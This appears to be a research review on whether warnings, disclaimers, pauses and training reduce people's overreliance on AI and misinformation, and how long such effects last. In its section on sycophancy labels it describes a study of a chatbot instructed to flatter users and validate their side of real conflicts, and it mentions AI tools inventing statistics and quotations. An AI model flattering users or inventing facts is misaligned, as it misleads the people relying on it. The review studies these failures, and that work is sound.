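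The next two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make biased or wrong recommendations. Unwarned participants read only that such systems can help reduce human error. In the last experiment, another group read the warning but worked without the AI.

| Experiment and group | Errors on critical samples, AI on | Errors on critical samples, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, warned | 17% | 14% |
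| Second experiment, unwarned | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment, warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment, unwarned | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, with 198 people, the warning almost halved overreliance. In the third, with 243 people, the same warning made no significant difference. Warned people who used the AI made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked without it.

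It is less clear whether the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's errors. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly after the AI was off, so the results don't show that the warning helped. Vicente and Matute argue that it did, because only unwarned people did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, but this doesn't compare warned and unwarned people directly.

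The case is stronger when the two experiments are combined. Weighted by group size, the error rate after the AI was turned off was 14% for warned people and 26% for unwarned people. While the AI was on, the gap was smaller (24% against 32%). The warning therefore seems to have improved what people learned from the AI more than how they handled its advice at the time. But when a sample's colours were evenly split and there was no right answer, warned people leaned towards the AI's error about as much as unwarned people did.

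The warning did no visible harm, as warned people made few errors where the AI was right. This is weak reassurance, because anyone who looked closely at a sample could see the answer. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes could not check its answers so easily, and they rejected many right ones. Warnings may work best on tasks where people need the AI least because they can check the answer themselves.

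### Lower trust and lower influence

A warning can make people trust the source of an answer less even when they can't check the answer. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) examined whether the answer then also influences people less. They ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans, who read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with seven related claims and their trust in AI-generated text, both from 0 to 10.

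Before reading the article, some people in the first experiment read a passage about why AI text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated text but not their agreement with the article's claims. Others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer did not significantly change trust or agreement. There was fairly clear evidence that neither the passage nor the disclaimer affected agreement, as the data were nearly six times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

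For the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues wrote a longer warning that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and experts. The new article contained such inventions. Trust fell again, but agreement with the article's claims did not fall significantly. Another group read the article and then a correction, and their agreement did fall. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed common criticisms of the theory. People who read both the warning and the correction agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never read the misleading article.

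The advance passage may still have helped. Its estimated effect on agreement in the second experiment was 0.25 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from the correction's 0.36. With about 100 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. They suggest that people who had read only the passage distrusted the article but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws that the correction pointed out.

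The correction has limited practical use because someone has to know that an answer is wrong before they can correct it, and a developer who knew would do better to change the answer. The experiments measured agreement with contested economic claims, which is not quite the same as accepting a wrong answer. No group read an accurate AI article on the same subject, so it is unclear whether either intervention would also have made people discount good arguments.

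Labels about flattery produced a similar split. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

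Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version said only that the chatbot was AI, a disclosure that recent legislative proposals have focused on. This version had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A second version added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

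These more explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the labels did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

In the paper's introduction, the researchers write that labels "do not reduce users' susceptibility" to the chatbot's influence, but in the discussion they claim only that labels do not reliably reduce it. The stronger wording is not justified for one of the two outcomes, people's belief that they were in the right. With the explicit labels, this belief fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 by which people's rating of the chatbot's objectivity fell. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective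 only if their data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For this belief, the confidence intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so it remains open whether the labels are ineffective.

The result for making amends is clearer, with estimates close to zero. For the label that mentioned harm, the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15. These labels therefore have little or no benefit. The experiment could not measure how much of the chatbot's influence remained despite the labels, because no group talked to a chatbot that would disagree.

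Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings, while a label appeals to deliberate judgement. In support of this, people who saw the labels felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot as people who did not. The researchers also point out that people readily accept that flattery can influence others but doubt that it can influence them. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

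### Can a disclaimer make an AI seem more trustworthy?

Disclaimers might backfire, because an assistant that admits it can be wrong may seem honest, and people may then trust it more. Todkar (2026) argues this in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey in which 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information.

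The survey contains little other support for the idea. Todkar does not report whether people trusted the AI texts more with a disclaimer than without one, which is the comparison needed to test it. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, but these ratings are hard to interpret because people rated its influence at 3.12 out of five even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 for the banner.

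Larger experiments that did compare people with and without a message suggest otherwise. The labels about sycophancy lowered trust, and ChatGPT's own disclaimer had no statistically significant effect on it. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues found the advice less helpful when a disclaimer followed it. There is no good evidence that users in general take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, though some individuals may well do so.

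### Making people pause

A system can slow people down instead of telling them that the AI may be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this only when people trusted the AI most. Participants solved 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

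These ratings helped predict what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. This is far higher than in other research on trust and reliance, partly because the researchers averaged behaviour at each trust level before calculating the correlations, which removes much of the variation between people and problems.

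The researchers tested pauses on school science questions, with about 30 people in each group. Whenever someone's trust was above eight, the screen showed the AI's recommendation with a request to consider it carefully, and the person had to wait ten seconds before finalizing their decision. At these moments, people relied less on wrong recommendations and made more correct decisions than a group without pauses.

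A delay alone does not seem to be enough. When trust was below five, some participants saw a message that the AI was thinking and waited ten seconds for its recommendation. This did not make them noticeably more willing to accept right answers. During the pause at high trust, by contrast, people could already see the recommendation and had been asked to think about it. The request and the wait always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

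Showing an intervention only when trust is high might also keep it from becoming routine. Srinivasan and Thomason compared occasional and constant use of short texts explaining why the AI might be wrong, but did not make this comparison for pauses. When people saw the texts only at moments of high trust, overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%. Texts that appeared with every recommendation helped less, and in one setting people who saw them did worse than people who saw none.

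In everyday use, however, a user's trust is hard to measure. People rarely rate their trust after each answer, and they often never learn whether the answer was right. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, but their estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with people's own ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and were poor at identifying moments of very high trust. An assistant relying on these estimates would pause at many of the wrong moments.

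### How often chatbots give medical disclaimers

Warnings can only help if people see them, and AI models have mostly stopped including them in answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to the questions that contained a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

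It is uncertain whether this decline has made users less careful, since the experiments on general disclaimers found small or inconsistent effects. But it means that people with a medical question will seldom see a warning in the answer itself. If they see one at all, it is more likely to be a fixed line near the chat box that is the same for every question.

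## Inoculation: how protection fades and what boosters restore

The known experiments on training AI users followed people for two days at most, but misinformation researchers have followed participants for a month or longer. Many of these researchers study inoculation, the approach Komissarov wants to use in AI courses. Much of its effect can disappear within days, but part sometimes remains after a month, and a second session may restore some of the loss.

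The people in these experiments judged climate claims, election rumours and social media posts, not answers from an AI assistant. So the results are a better guide to how the effect of a short lesson fades than to how much such a lesson would reduce overreliance on AI.

### Why protection might fade

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A weak dose of a misleading argument, along with its refutation, should prepare people to resist the full version. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) describes two components of inoculation. The first warns people that groups with political aims often distort information. The second refutes the misleading message in advance and explains its faulty reasoning.

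The refutation can address one false claim or a technique used in many. Lewandowsky and Yesilada made a five-minute video about three techniques: hasty generalisation, emotional appeals and setting groups against each other. Its examples came from politics in general and never mentioned Islam. They randomly assigned 591 people in Britain to watch either this video or one about bitcoin, and then an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video. Those who had seen the video about techniques found both kinds of extremist video less reliable and agreed with them less. Teaching people about techniques can therefore protect them on topics the lesson doesn't cover, at least when they are tested immediately, as they were here.

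There are two main explanations for why such protection fades. According to the motivation account, the warning makes people feel threatened, so they make an effort to argue against misleading messages, but they stop as the feeling wears off. According to the memory account, people forget what the lesson taught them. A fresh warning should therefore work as a booster if people have lost motivation, and a summary of the lesson should work if they have forgotten it. Both accounts can be true, because motivated people may learn the lesson better.

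Pfau, Compton and colleagues, in *Counterarguing is very robust across time*, found that inoculated people's output of counterarguments stayed stable over time. This counts against the idea that protection fades simply because people lose motivation, since they would probably have argued back less if they had stopped caring. The number of counterarguments doesn't show whether they were still good ones.

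### Protection over a month

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments on duration, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They inoculated people in the United States with a text, a game or a short video, and analysed data from 11,759 participants in five experiments. Some participants also received a booster about eight or nine days later.

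The table gives the difference between inoculated and untrained people in standard deviations. An effect of 0.74 means the average inoculated person did better than about 77% of untrained people, and an effect of 0.28 means they did better than about 61%. The video figures come from the last of three video experiments.

| Format | Same day | 8 or 9 days | 29 days, no booster | 29 days, with booster |
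|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text dealt with a single false claim, that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. Inoculated participants read a message about the scientific consensus and about false petitions that dispute it, while the control group sorted words. Later, everyone read such a petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Each of the 1,825 people in the final sample took the test after only one of the three delays.

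On the first day, the petition lowered the control group's average estimate of the consensus from 84% to 80%, while the inoculated group's estimate rose from 85% to 92%. If the message had only protected people from the petition, the inoculated group's estimate would have stayed at about 85%. The rise suggests that they also learned how strong the consensus is. That rise accounts for more than half of the 12-point difference between the groups, so some of what faded later may have been memory of a fact rather than resistance to a misleading argument.

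In the game, *Bad News*, players spread fake news on a simulated social network and learn six common manipulation techniques. Afterwards, they rate the reliability of misleading posts. The effect was large on the first day but no longer significant after nine days. However, so many people dropped out that the groups had about 135 members each instead of the planned 220. The 95% confidence interval at nine days runs from just below zero to 0.50, which includes the 0.38 that remained after eight days in the text experiment. It is therefore uncertain whether protection fades faster after the game than after the text.

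Even if it does, the reason may be the content rather than the format. Maertens and colleagues suggest that a few specific facts are easier to remember and apply than a set of general techniques. They cite an experiment by Basol and colleagues in which a text and a game both taught techniques, and the effect of the text faded faster. If content matters more than format, a lesson on one known AI error, such as invented citations, might last longer than a general lesson on how language models fail, but it would cover fewer mistakes. No one seems to have tested this with AI users.

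The video lasted 30 seconds and explained how emotional language can manipulate people. In the last experiment, 78% of its immediate effect remained after 29 days. In the earlier video experiments, the effect stopped being significant within two weeks. The paper's summary says that texts and videos can work for a month, while its discussion, which refers to different experiments, says that the effects of the game and video lost significance within two weeks.

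One possible reason is that everyone in the last experiment took a test right after the first video, which may have refreshed what they had learned. Another is the makeup of the group that finished. Only 2,220 of the 5,703 people who gave usable answers on the first day completed all three sessions on time, and they averaged 53 years old, compared with 46 in the earlier video experiments.

Research on other ways of countering misinformation also suggests that effects fade quickly. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024) summarises several studies without boosters. In one, the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week. The effects of a media literacy lesson started smaller and fell from 0.20 to 0.08 in the United States and from 0.13 to 0.05 in India. Between 29% and 40% of the original effect remained in each case.

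A more recent experiment found a smaller decline in protection. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruited 5,432 American voters before the 2024 presidential election. Some read an AI-written article or talked with a chatbot that refuted rumours about voter fraud or outdated voter lists, and others received similar AI-written material on a neutral topic. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement from 0 to 10. The refutations lowered agreement by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 points one to three weeks later. Agreement with rumours that the material had not covered fell by 0.48 points and was still 0.44 points lower at the follow-up.

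About 80% of the voters came back, far more than in the experiments on boosters. But the effects were small, and the margins of error were wide enough that the drop from 0.32 to 0.20 could be due to chance. The material also increased trust in the national election at first, but this effect was no longer significant after the vote, when the result had changed many people's trust.

### How the loss slows down

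In the new text experiment, about half of the effect had gone after eight days, an earlier decline than previous research had suggested. Maertens and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that put the start of decay at about two weeks. An earlier experiment with the climate text had found no significant loss after one week, and some inoculation researchers even thought that protection would grow in the first few days as the lesson sank in.

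How much is left after several months depends on whether the loss continues at the same rate. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion every day. The exponential curve through the first two results of the text experiment is:

*d*(*t*) = 0.74 × e^(−0.082*t*)

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations and *t* is the number of days since the lesson. The calculated effect halves about every eight and a half days and reaches 0.07 on day 29. The measured effect that day was 0.28, four times as large.

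Forgetting often slows down, because what people still know after a week tends to be what they have learned best. A power curve describes this pattern:

*d*(*t*) = 0.74 × (1 + *t*)^(−0.30)

This curve also passes through the first two results, but it predicts 0.27 on day 29, almost exactly the measured value. The two curves differ much more over longer periods, for which there are no measurements.

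| Days since the lesson | Exponential curve | Power curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 29 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 90 | less than 0.01 | 0.19 | – |
| 365 | 0.00 | 0.13 | – |

If the power curve is roughly right, most of the loss happens in the first week, and the remaining protection fades slowly enough that some is left at the end of the year. A school that tested its pupils after a week and assumed a straight-line decline would wrongly expect the effect to be gone by day 17. The effect at the end of the year would be only 0.13, so researchers would need more than 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Many studies that found no long-term effect could have missed one of this size.

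Three measurements can't establish the shape of the curve, though. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.58 to 0.90 on the first day, from 0.21 to 0.56 after eight days and from 0.09 to 0.47 after 29 days. An exponential curve that starts at 0.65 and halves every 20 days also passes through all three intervals. On that curve, the effect would be only 0.03 after three months, compared with 0.19 on the power curve.

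Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 24% of participants missed the eight-day test and 48% missed the 29-day test. If careful people were more likely both to return and to remember the lesson, the figure of 0.28 is too high for the average participant and the decline is steeper than it looks.

Maertens and colleagues call the decay exponential, but they use the word loosely to mean that more of the effect disappears early on, which is true of both curves. Someone planning a course needs to know whether the loss slows down enough to leave a useful effect, and finding out would take further tests after three, six and twelve months.

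### Memory and protection after a booster

In the text experiment, the booster was a second reading of the original message. At 29 days, people who had read it twice were better protected than untrained people by 0.48 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had read it once was 0.19 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.085 after correction for multiple comparisons).

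The second reading should give some advantage just because it was more recent. The power curve predicts an effect of 0.29 for a single lesson 21 days before the test, only slightly more than the 0.27 for a lesson 29 days before it. If the effect of 0.48 is accurate, two readings did more than one recent reading would have. However, the confidence interval for that effect extends down to 0.29, and no group read the message for the first time on the day of the booster, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of recency.

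The other boosters were three videos and a five-minute version of the game, in which players reviewed three techniques in a new scenario. One video repeated the original. Another explained emotional language again but left out the warning and the dramatic music. The third kept the threatening mood but left out the explanation.

The next table compares people who had a booster with people who had only the first lesson. Memory is the score on a quiz about the lesson, and protection is the outcome each experiment measured. For the videos, the gain in protection is the difference between the published effects with and without a booster.

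| Booster | Gain in memory at 29 days | Gain in protection at 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text, repeated | 0.74 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Game, short version | 0.54 | No significant protection with or without it |
| Video, repeated | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Video, explanation only | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Video, threat only | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.03 |

The video with only an explanation worked best. Its advantage of 0.21 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The boosted effect of 0.44 was about one and a half times the immediate effect of 0.30, though Maertens and colleagues describe this as 100% retention of the original effect. The increase may be partly because the immediate figure includes thousands of people who later dropped out. The booster may also have taught people something they had missed the first time.

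Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main reason protection lasts, and that motivation helps mostly by making people remember more. Across the experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson tended to resist misinformation better, and in statistical models, memory accounted for much of inoculation's effect. But these results could also arise if attentive people both remember more and judge posts more carefully, whatever the lesson taught them.

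The boosters test the memory account more directly, because the researchers assigned them at random, but the results support it only in part. Four of the five boosters improved memory, but only one clearly improved protection. The repeated video improved memory slightly more than the explanation did, yet it added almost nothing to protection. The quizzes may have measured the wrong kind of memory. They asked about things like the topic of the messages or an example from the video, which a person can remember without being able to recognise a new case of manipulation.

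The failure of the threat-only video is only weak evidence against the motivation account. The video was supposed to make people more motivated to resist misinformation, but it didn't raise their self-reported motivation (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), so the experiment couldn't show what a change in motivation would do. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, the inoculation researcher John Banas also doubted that the video could have worked, because people who feel threatened still need something to think through and remember. Maertens and colleagues agreed and added the point to their discussion.

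Another reviewer, who remained anonymous, objected to the comparison with vaccines. Childhood vaccines protect people for years or decades, whereas much of this protection disappeared within a month, so the reviewer thought "providing information" was a more honest description. The reviewer also thought it unfair to call 30 days "long-term" in the title. The researchers replied that the analogy concerns the procedure, not the result, and that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term. They kept both terms but added that psychological inoculation is weaker than a vaccine and wears off faster.

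The reply on "long-term" may be correct within memory research, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know whether the effects of one course will last until the next. In the same reply, Maertens and colleagues predicted from their theory that protection would very likely last for many months after more than five boosters. None of their experiments gave anyone more than one booster or varied the gap between sessions.

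### Tests as boosters

A test can also refresh what people have learned, even without another lesson. Maertens, Roozenbeek and two colleagues found signs of this in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021). Participants played either *Bad News* or Tetris and rated how reliable headlines were. In one experiment, participants rated headlines again at regular intervals, and the effect of *Bad News* remained stable for at least three months. In another, participants weren't tested again until two months after the game, and by then the effect was no longer significant.

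The average ratings appear in Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Lower ratings mean people found fake news less reliable.

| | Before the game | Right after it | At the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests for three months: Tetris | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Regular tests for three months: *Bad News* | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 |
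| No test for two months: Tetris | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
| No test for two months: *Bad News* | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 |

The effect of *Bad News* is the fall in its players' ratings minus the fall among Tetris players. With regular tests, this effect was 0.53 points both right after the game and three months later. Without them, it fell from 0.43 to 0.15 points in two months, so about a third remained. The Tetris players who took regular tests became only slightly more sceptical, which suggests that the tests taught people little by themselves. Instead, the tests seem to have helped *Bad News* players retain what they had learned from the game.

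However, Maertens and colleagues did not randomly assign people to take regular tests or none. The two experiments had different participants, and no group had more than 60 people at the end. People might also have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. A third experiment used new headlines to check for this, and the researchers concluded that memorised answers did not explain the lasting effect.

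The video experiments also suggest that an early test helps the effect last. The effect lasted a month when everyone took a test on the first day, but disappeared within two weeks in an earlier experiment in which each person took only one test. This again compares separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving everyone the same lesson, testing a random half of them after a week, and testing everyone after three months.

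If tests act as boosters, studies that repeatedly test the same people will overestimate how long a single lesson lasts. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a different group after each delay, as in the text experiment, although this requires many more participants. Schools and employers could use the effect by giving short quizzes with both right and wrong AI answers, which would measure whether people still notice errors and might also help them keep noticing. So far, the evidence that tests act as boosters comes only from studies using headlines and social media posts.

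### Suspicion of accurate content

Several of these results don't show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious. The text experiment used only one question about one fact. In the game experiment, the main outcome was how people rated misleading posts, so someone who came to distrust every post would have scored well.

The earlier experiments with *Bad News* give some reason for concern, because right after the game, players also rated real news as less reliable than before. Compared with the Tetris players, their ratings fell by 0.43 points in the experiment with regular tests and by 0.27 points in the other. The 0.43-point drop was almost as large as the effect on fake news in the same experiment.

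The suspicion of real news seems to have faded, though. After three months of regular tests, it had shrunk from 0.43 to 0.15 points, while the effect on fake news was as strong as on the first day. In the other experiment, it had disappeared after two months. Perhaps a lesson first makes people wary of everything, and they later become more selective. But each experiment used only three real headlines, and the researchers consider the scores unreliable. They point to a related study in which players' ratings of real news went up.

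The video experiments used a better measure. Maertens and colleagues wrote a manipulative and a neutral post for each of ten news stories, and showed each participant one post per story. They scored people on the difference between their ratings of the manipulative and the neutral posts. Becoming equally suspicious of every post would not have raised the score, so the lasting effect of 0.23 is harder to explain by blanket caution than the text or game results are.

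But this score measures whether people recognise manipulative language, not whether they can tell true from false. As an anonymous reviewer pointed out, truthful posts can be manipulative too. The difference matters even more for AI assistants, which often state an invented fact in the same calm tone as a correct one. A user trained to look for emotional language would have no reason to doubt the invented fact.

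## Debiasing and calibration training: what is retained and what transfers

People can retain what they learned in training without it helping them avoid a new kind of error. Researchers therefore have to measure retention separately from transfer, which is the effect of training on tasks unlike those practiced.

Suppose a paralegal takes a course on AI errors and practises looking up every court case that an assistant cites. Six months later, she still catches an invented case in a draft, so she has retained the lesson. That afternoon, she misses a wrong notice period in the assistant's summary of a contract. She could have checked the contract as easily as the case, but the lesson did not transfer. Her employer would need to test her on both tasks to see this, because testing only invented cases would suggest that the course had solved the problem, and testing only contracts would suggest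 that she had forgotten the lesson.

Psychologists have studied retention and transfer in debiasing, training meant to reduce systematic errors of judgement. A common target is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Calibration training similarly aims to make people as confident as their accuracy warrants. Participants in these studies solved puzzles, business cases and forecasting questions without advice from an AI, so the results don't measure overreliance on AI. But researchers followed some participants for months, much longer than in the known experiments on training AI users.

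### How few studies have tested either

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for debiasing experiments that tested retention or transfer. For retention, they required a test at least two weeks after the training. For transfer, they required a change in real behaviour, not just in answers to a new set of similar questions. The situation had to be realistic and unlike the training, and participants could not know that anyone was measuring their bias.

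The search produced 86 records, including 34 duplicates. Of the other 52, 29 did not properly test a way of reducing cognitive bias, six tested transfer only to similar tasks, and five tested neither retention nor transfer. The remaining 12 papers described 17 experiments. All 12 tested retention, but only one tested transfer.

Most of the 12 papers found that some effect remained, though none followed people for longer than 12 weeks. Eleven of them studied computer games or videos, often aimed at the same few biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were more varied. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that debiasing substantially improves decisions in real life, and they call for studies lasting at least a year. The review found only one paper on transfer, so it can't show that transfer usually fails.

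More recent work has added much more evidence on whether debiasing works than on how long it lasts. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found modest effects where the training worked. According to *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland news release about the review, training on a range of biases helped students most.

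In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues gave about 40 minutes of training to 56 analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 116 master's students. Confirmation bias fell about as much in the experienced analysts as in the students. However, the study had no untrained group, and everyone took the second test right after the training.

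### Retention on familiar kinds of questions

Of the 12 papers, only *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) didn't study a game or video, and its results are the least encouraging. The researchers gave 100 Hungarian students three hours of training on ten biases, while 54 others received none. For some biases, the training was only a lecture with examples and advice. For the rest, students also compared different stories containing the same mistake, thought of times when they might make it themselves, and planned how to avoid it.

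Four weeks later, students who had made these comparisons did better than untrained students on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as trusting a small sample too much, but students who had only heard the lecture did not. Neither kind of training significantly reduced five other biases, including overconfidence and the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been invested in it. The original analysis found an improvement in one individual bias, insensitivity to sample size (p = 0.03), although Korteling and colleagues write that none improved. Since the researchers tested nine biases, that one improvement could easily be due to chance.

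The experiment is weak evidence that people forgot what they had learned. Aczel and colleagues did not test anyone right after the training, so the students may never have improved on the other biases. The test also had only one question for each bias. With about 50 students in each group, a simple comparison of right answers to one question has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 28 percentage points or more.

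People retained much more in two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015). The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their own decisions were and practised on new problems. The video covered the same three biases and gave advice on avoiding them, but viewers did not practise or receive feedback.

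Everyone took a test before the training, right after it, and eight or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far bias scores had fallen from their starting level.

| Training | Right after | At the delayed test | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 75% |
| First experiment, video (8 weeks) | 19% | 20% | 108% |
| Second experiment, game (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 74% |
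| Second experiment, video (12 weeks) | 26% | 19% | 75% |

About a fifth of the participants missed the delayed test, so the two columns of scores don't describe exactly the same people. More seriously, neither experiment had an untrained group, and people can improve just by taking a test several times. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and others in which people watched a video unrelated to bias, yet scored better eight weeks later than they had right after watching it. They improved less than people who played the training games, but repeated testing probably explains some of the reduction in the table. The comparison between game and video is more trustworthy, because both groups took the same tests.

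The first experiment also tested kinds of confirmation bias that the game had not taught. On these, players improved by 0.79 standard deviations at first and were still 0.65 better after eight weeks. On the kinds the game had taught, the improvement fell from 0.78 to 0.24. After adjustment for starting scores, taught and untaught kinds did not differ significantly at the delayed test. Morewedge and colleagues take these results as a sign that players had learned something general. That may be right, but people don't usually retain untaught material better than taught material, and familiarity with the test would also explain gains on the untaught kinds.

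*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared university students who took a semester-long critical thinking class with a control group who took other introductory philosophy classes. The critical thinking class taught five rules, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. The teacher introduced each rule with a case that almost everyone gets right, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students had publicly accepted the rule, they spent the rest of the semester applying it to harder cases, mixed with problems about the other rules. When they made a mistake, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

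Students rated how strongly the facts given supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). Most of the arguments broke one of the rules, but two were sound. A student who had merely become suspicious of every argument would have rated the sound ones lower too. The averages below cover the 94 students who also took a test with new questions 16 months after the course. They exclude the rule on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely, because students in both groups mostly avoided this mistake from the start.

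| | Before the course | End of the course | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four flawed arguments, trained students | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Four flawed arguments, control students | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Two sound arguments, trained students | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Two sound arguments, control students | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

At the end of the course, trained students rated the flawed arguments 2.9 points lower than control students did. After 16 months, the gap was still 1.9 points, about two thirds of the original. By then, trained students also rated the sound arguments 0.6 points lower than control students did, which suggests they had become somewhat more cautious about all arguments. But the gap was three times as large for flawed arguments, so most of the lasting effect seems to be a better ability to tell flawed arguments from sound ones.

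The study has several weaknesses. Students chose their own courses, and only 28 of the 113 trained students took the last test. One of the researchers taught the course, and the last test had the same format as the earlier ones. Bishop and colleagues report effects above 0.8 standard deviations for all four biases, but for the students who returned, these figures combine all three tests. At the last test alone, more than a year after the course ended, the effect was smaller but still large, at about 0.64, for one of the biases, overlooking that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

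### Transfer to an unannounced task

People can retain a lesson for problems like those used to teach it but lose it for others. Aczel and colleagues describe an experiment by Fong and Nisbett, who taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from one of two subject areas. Right after the lesson, people reasoned equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they did better in the area their examples had come from. If training on AI errors works the same way, a course could seem to protect users across many tasks right after it ends, but two weeks later protect them mainly on tasks like its examples.

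Only one paper on transfer met the review's criteria, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). The researchers offered graduate business students in France a session with the game about the missing neighbour. The students also worked on a business case in an ordinary class with a different teacher, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. When they worked on the case, some had already played the game and others had not.

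The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Each student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the prize money favour racing. The engine will almost certainly fail in the cold weather that day, but students can see this only by comparing two charts with different scales. A student who looks mainly for reasons to race is likely to stop after the first chart, where the effect of temperature seems unclear.

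Among the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students, a reduction of 13 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* first gave this figure as 29% but now gives 19%, which matches the results. Korteling and colleagues misread the figure as the share of students who showed transfer and dismissed it as too low. A single yes-or-no decision can't show how many students applied the lesson, because some would have chosen not to race even without training.

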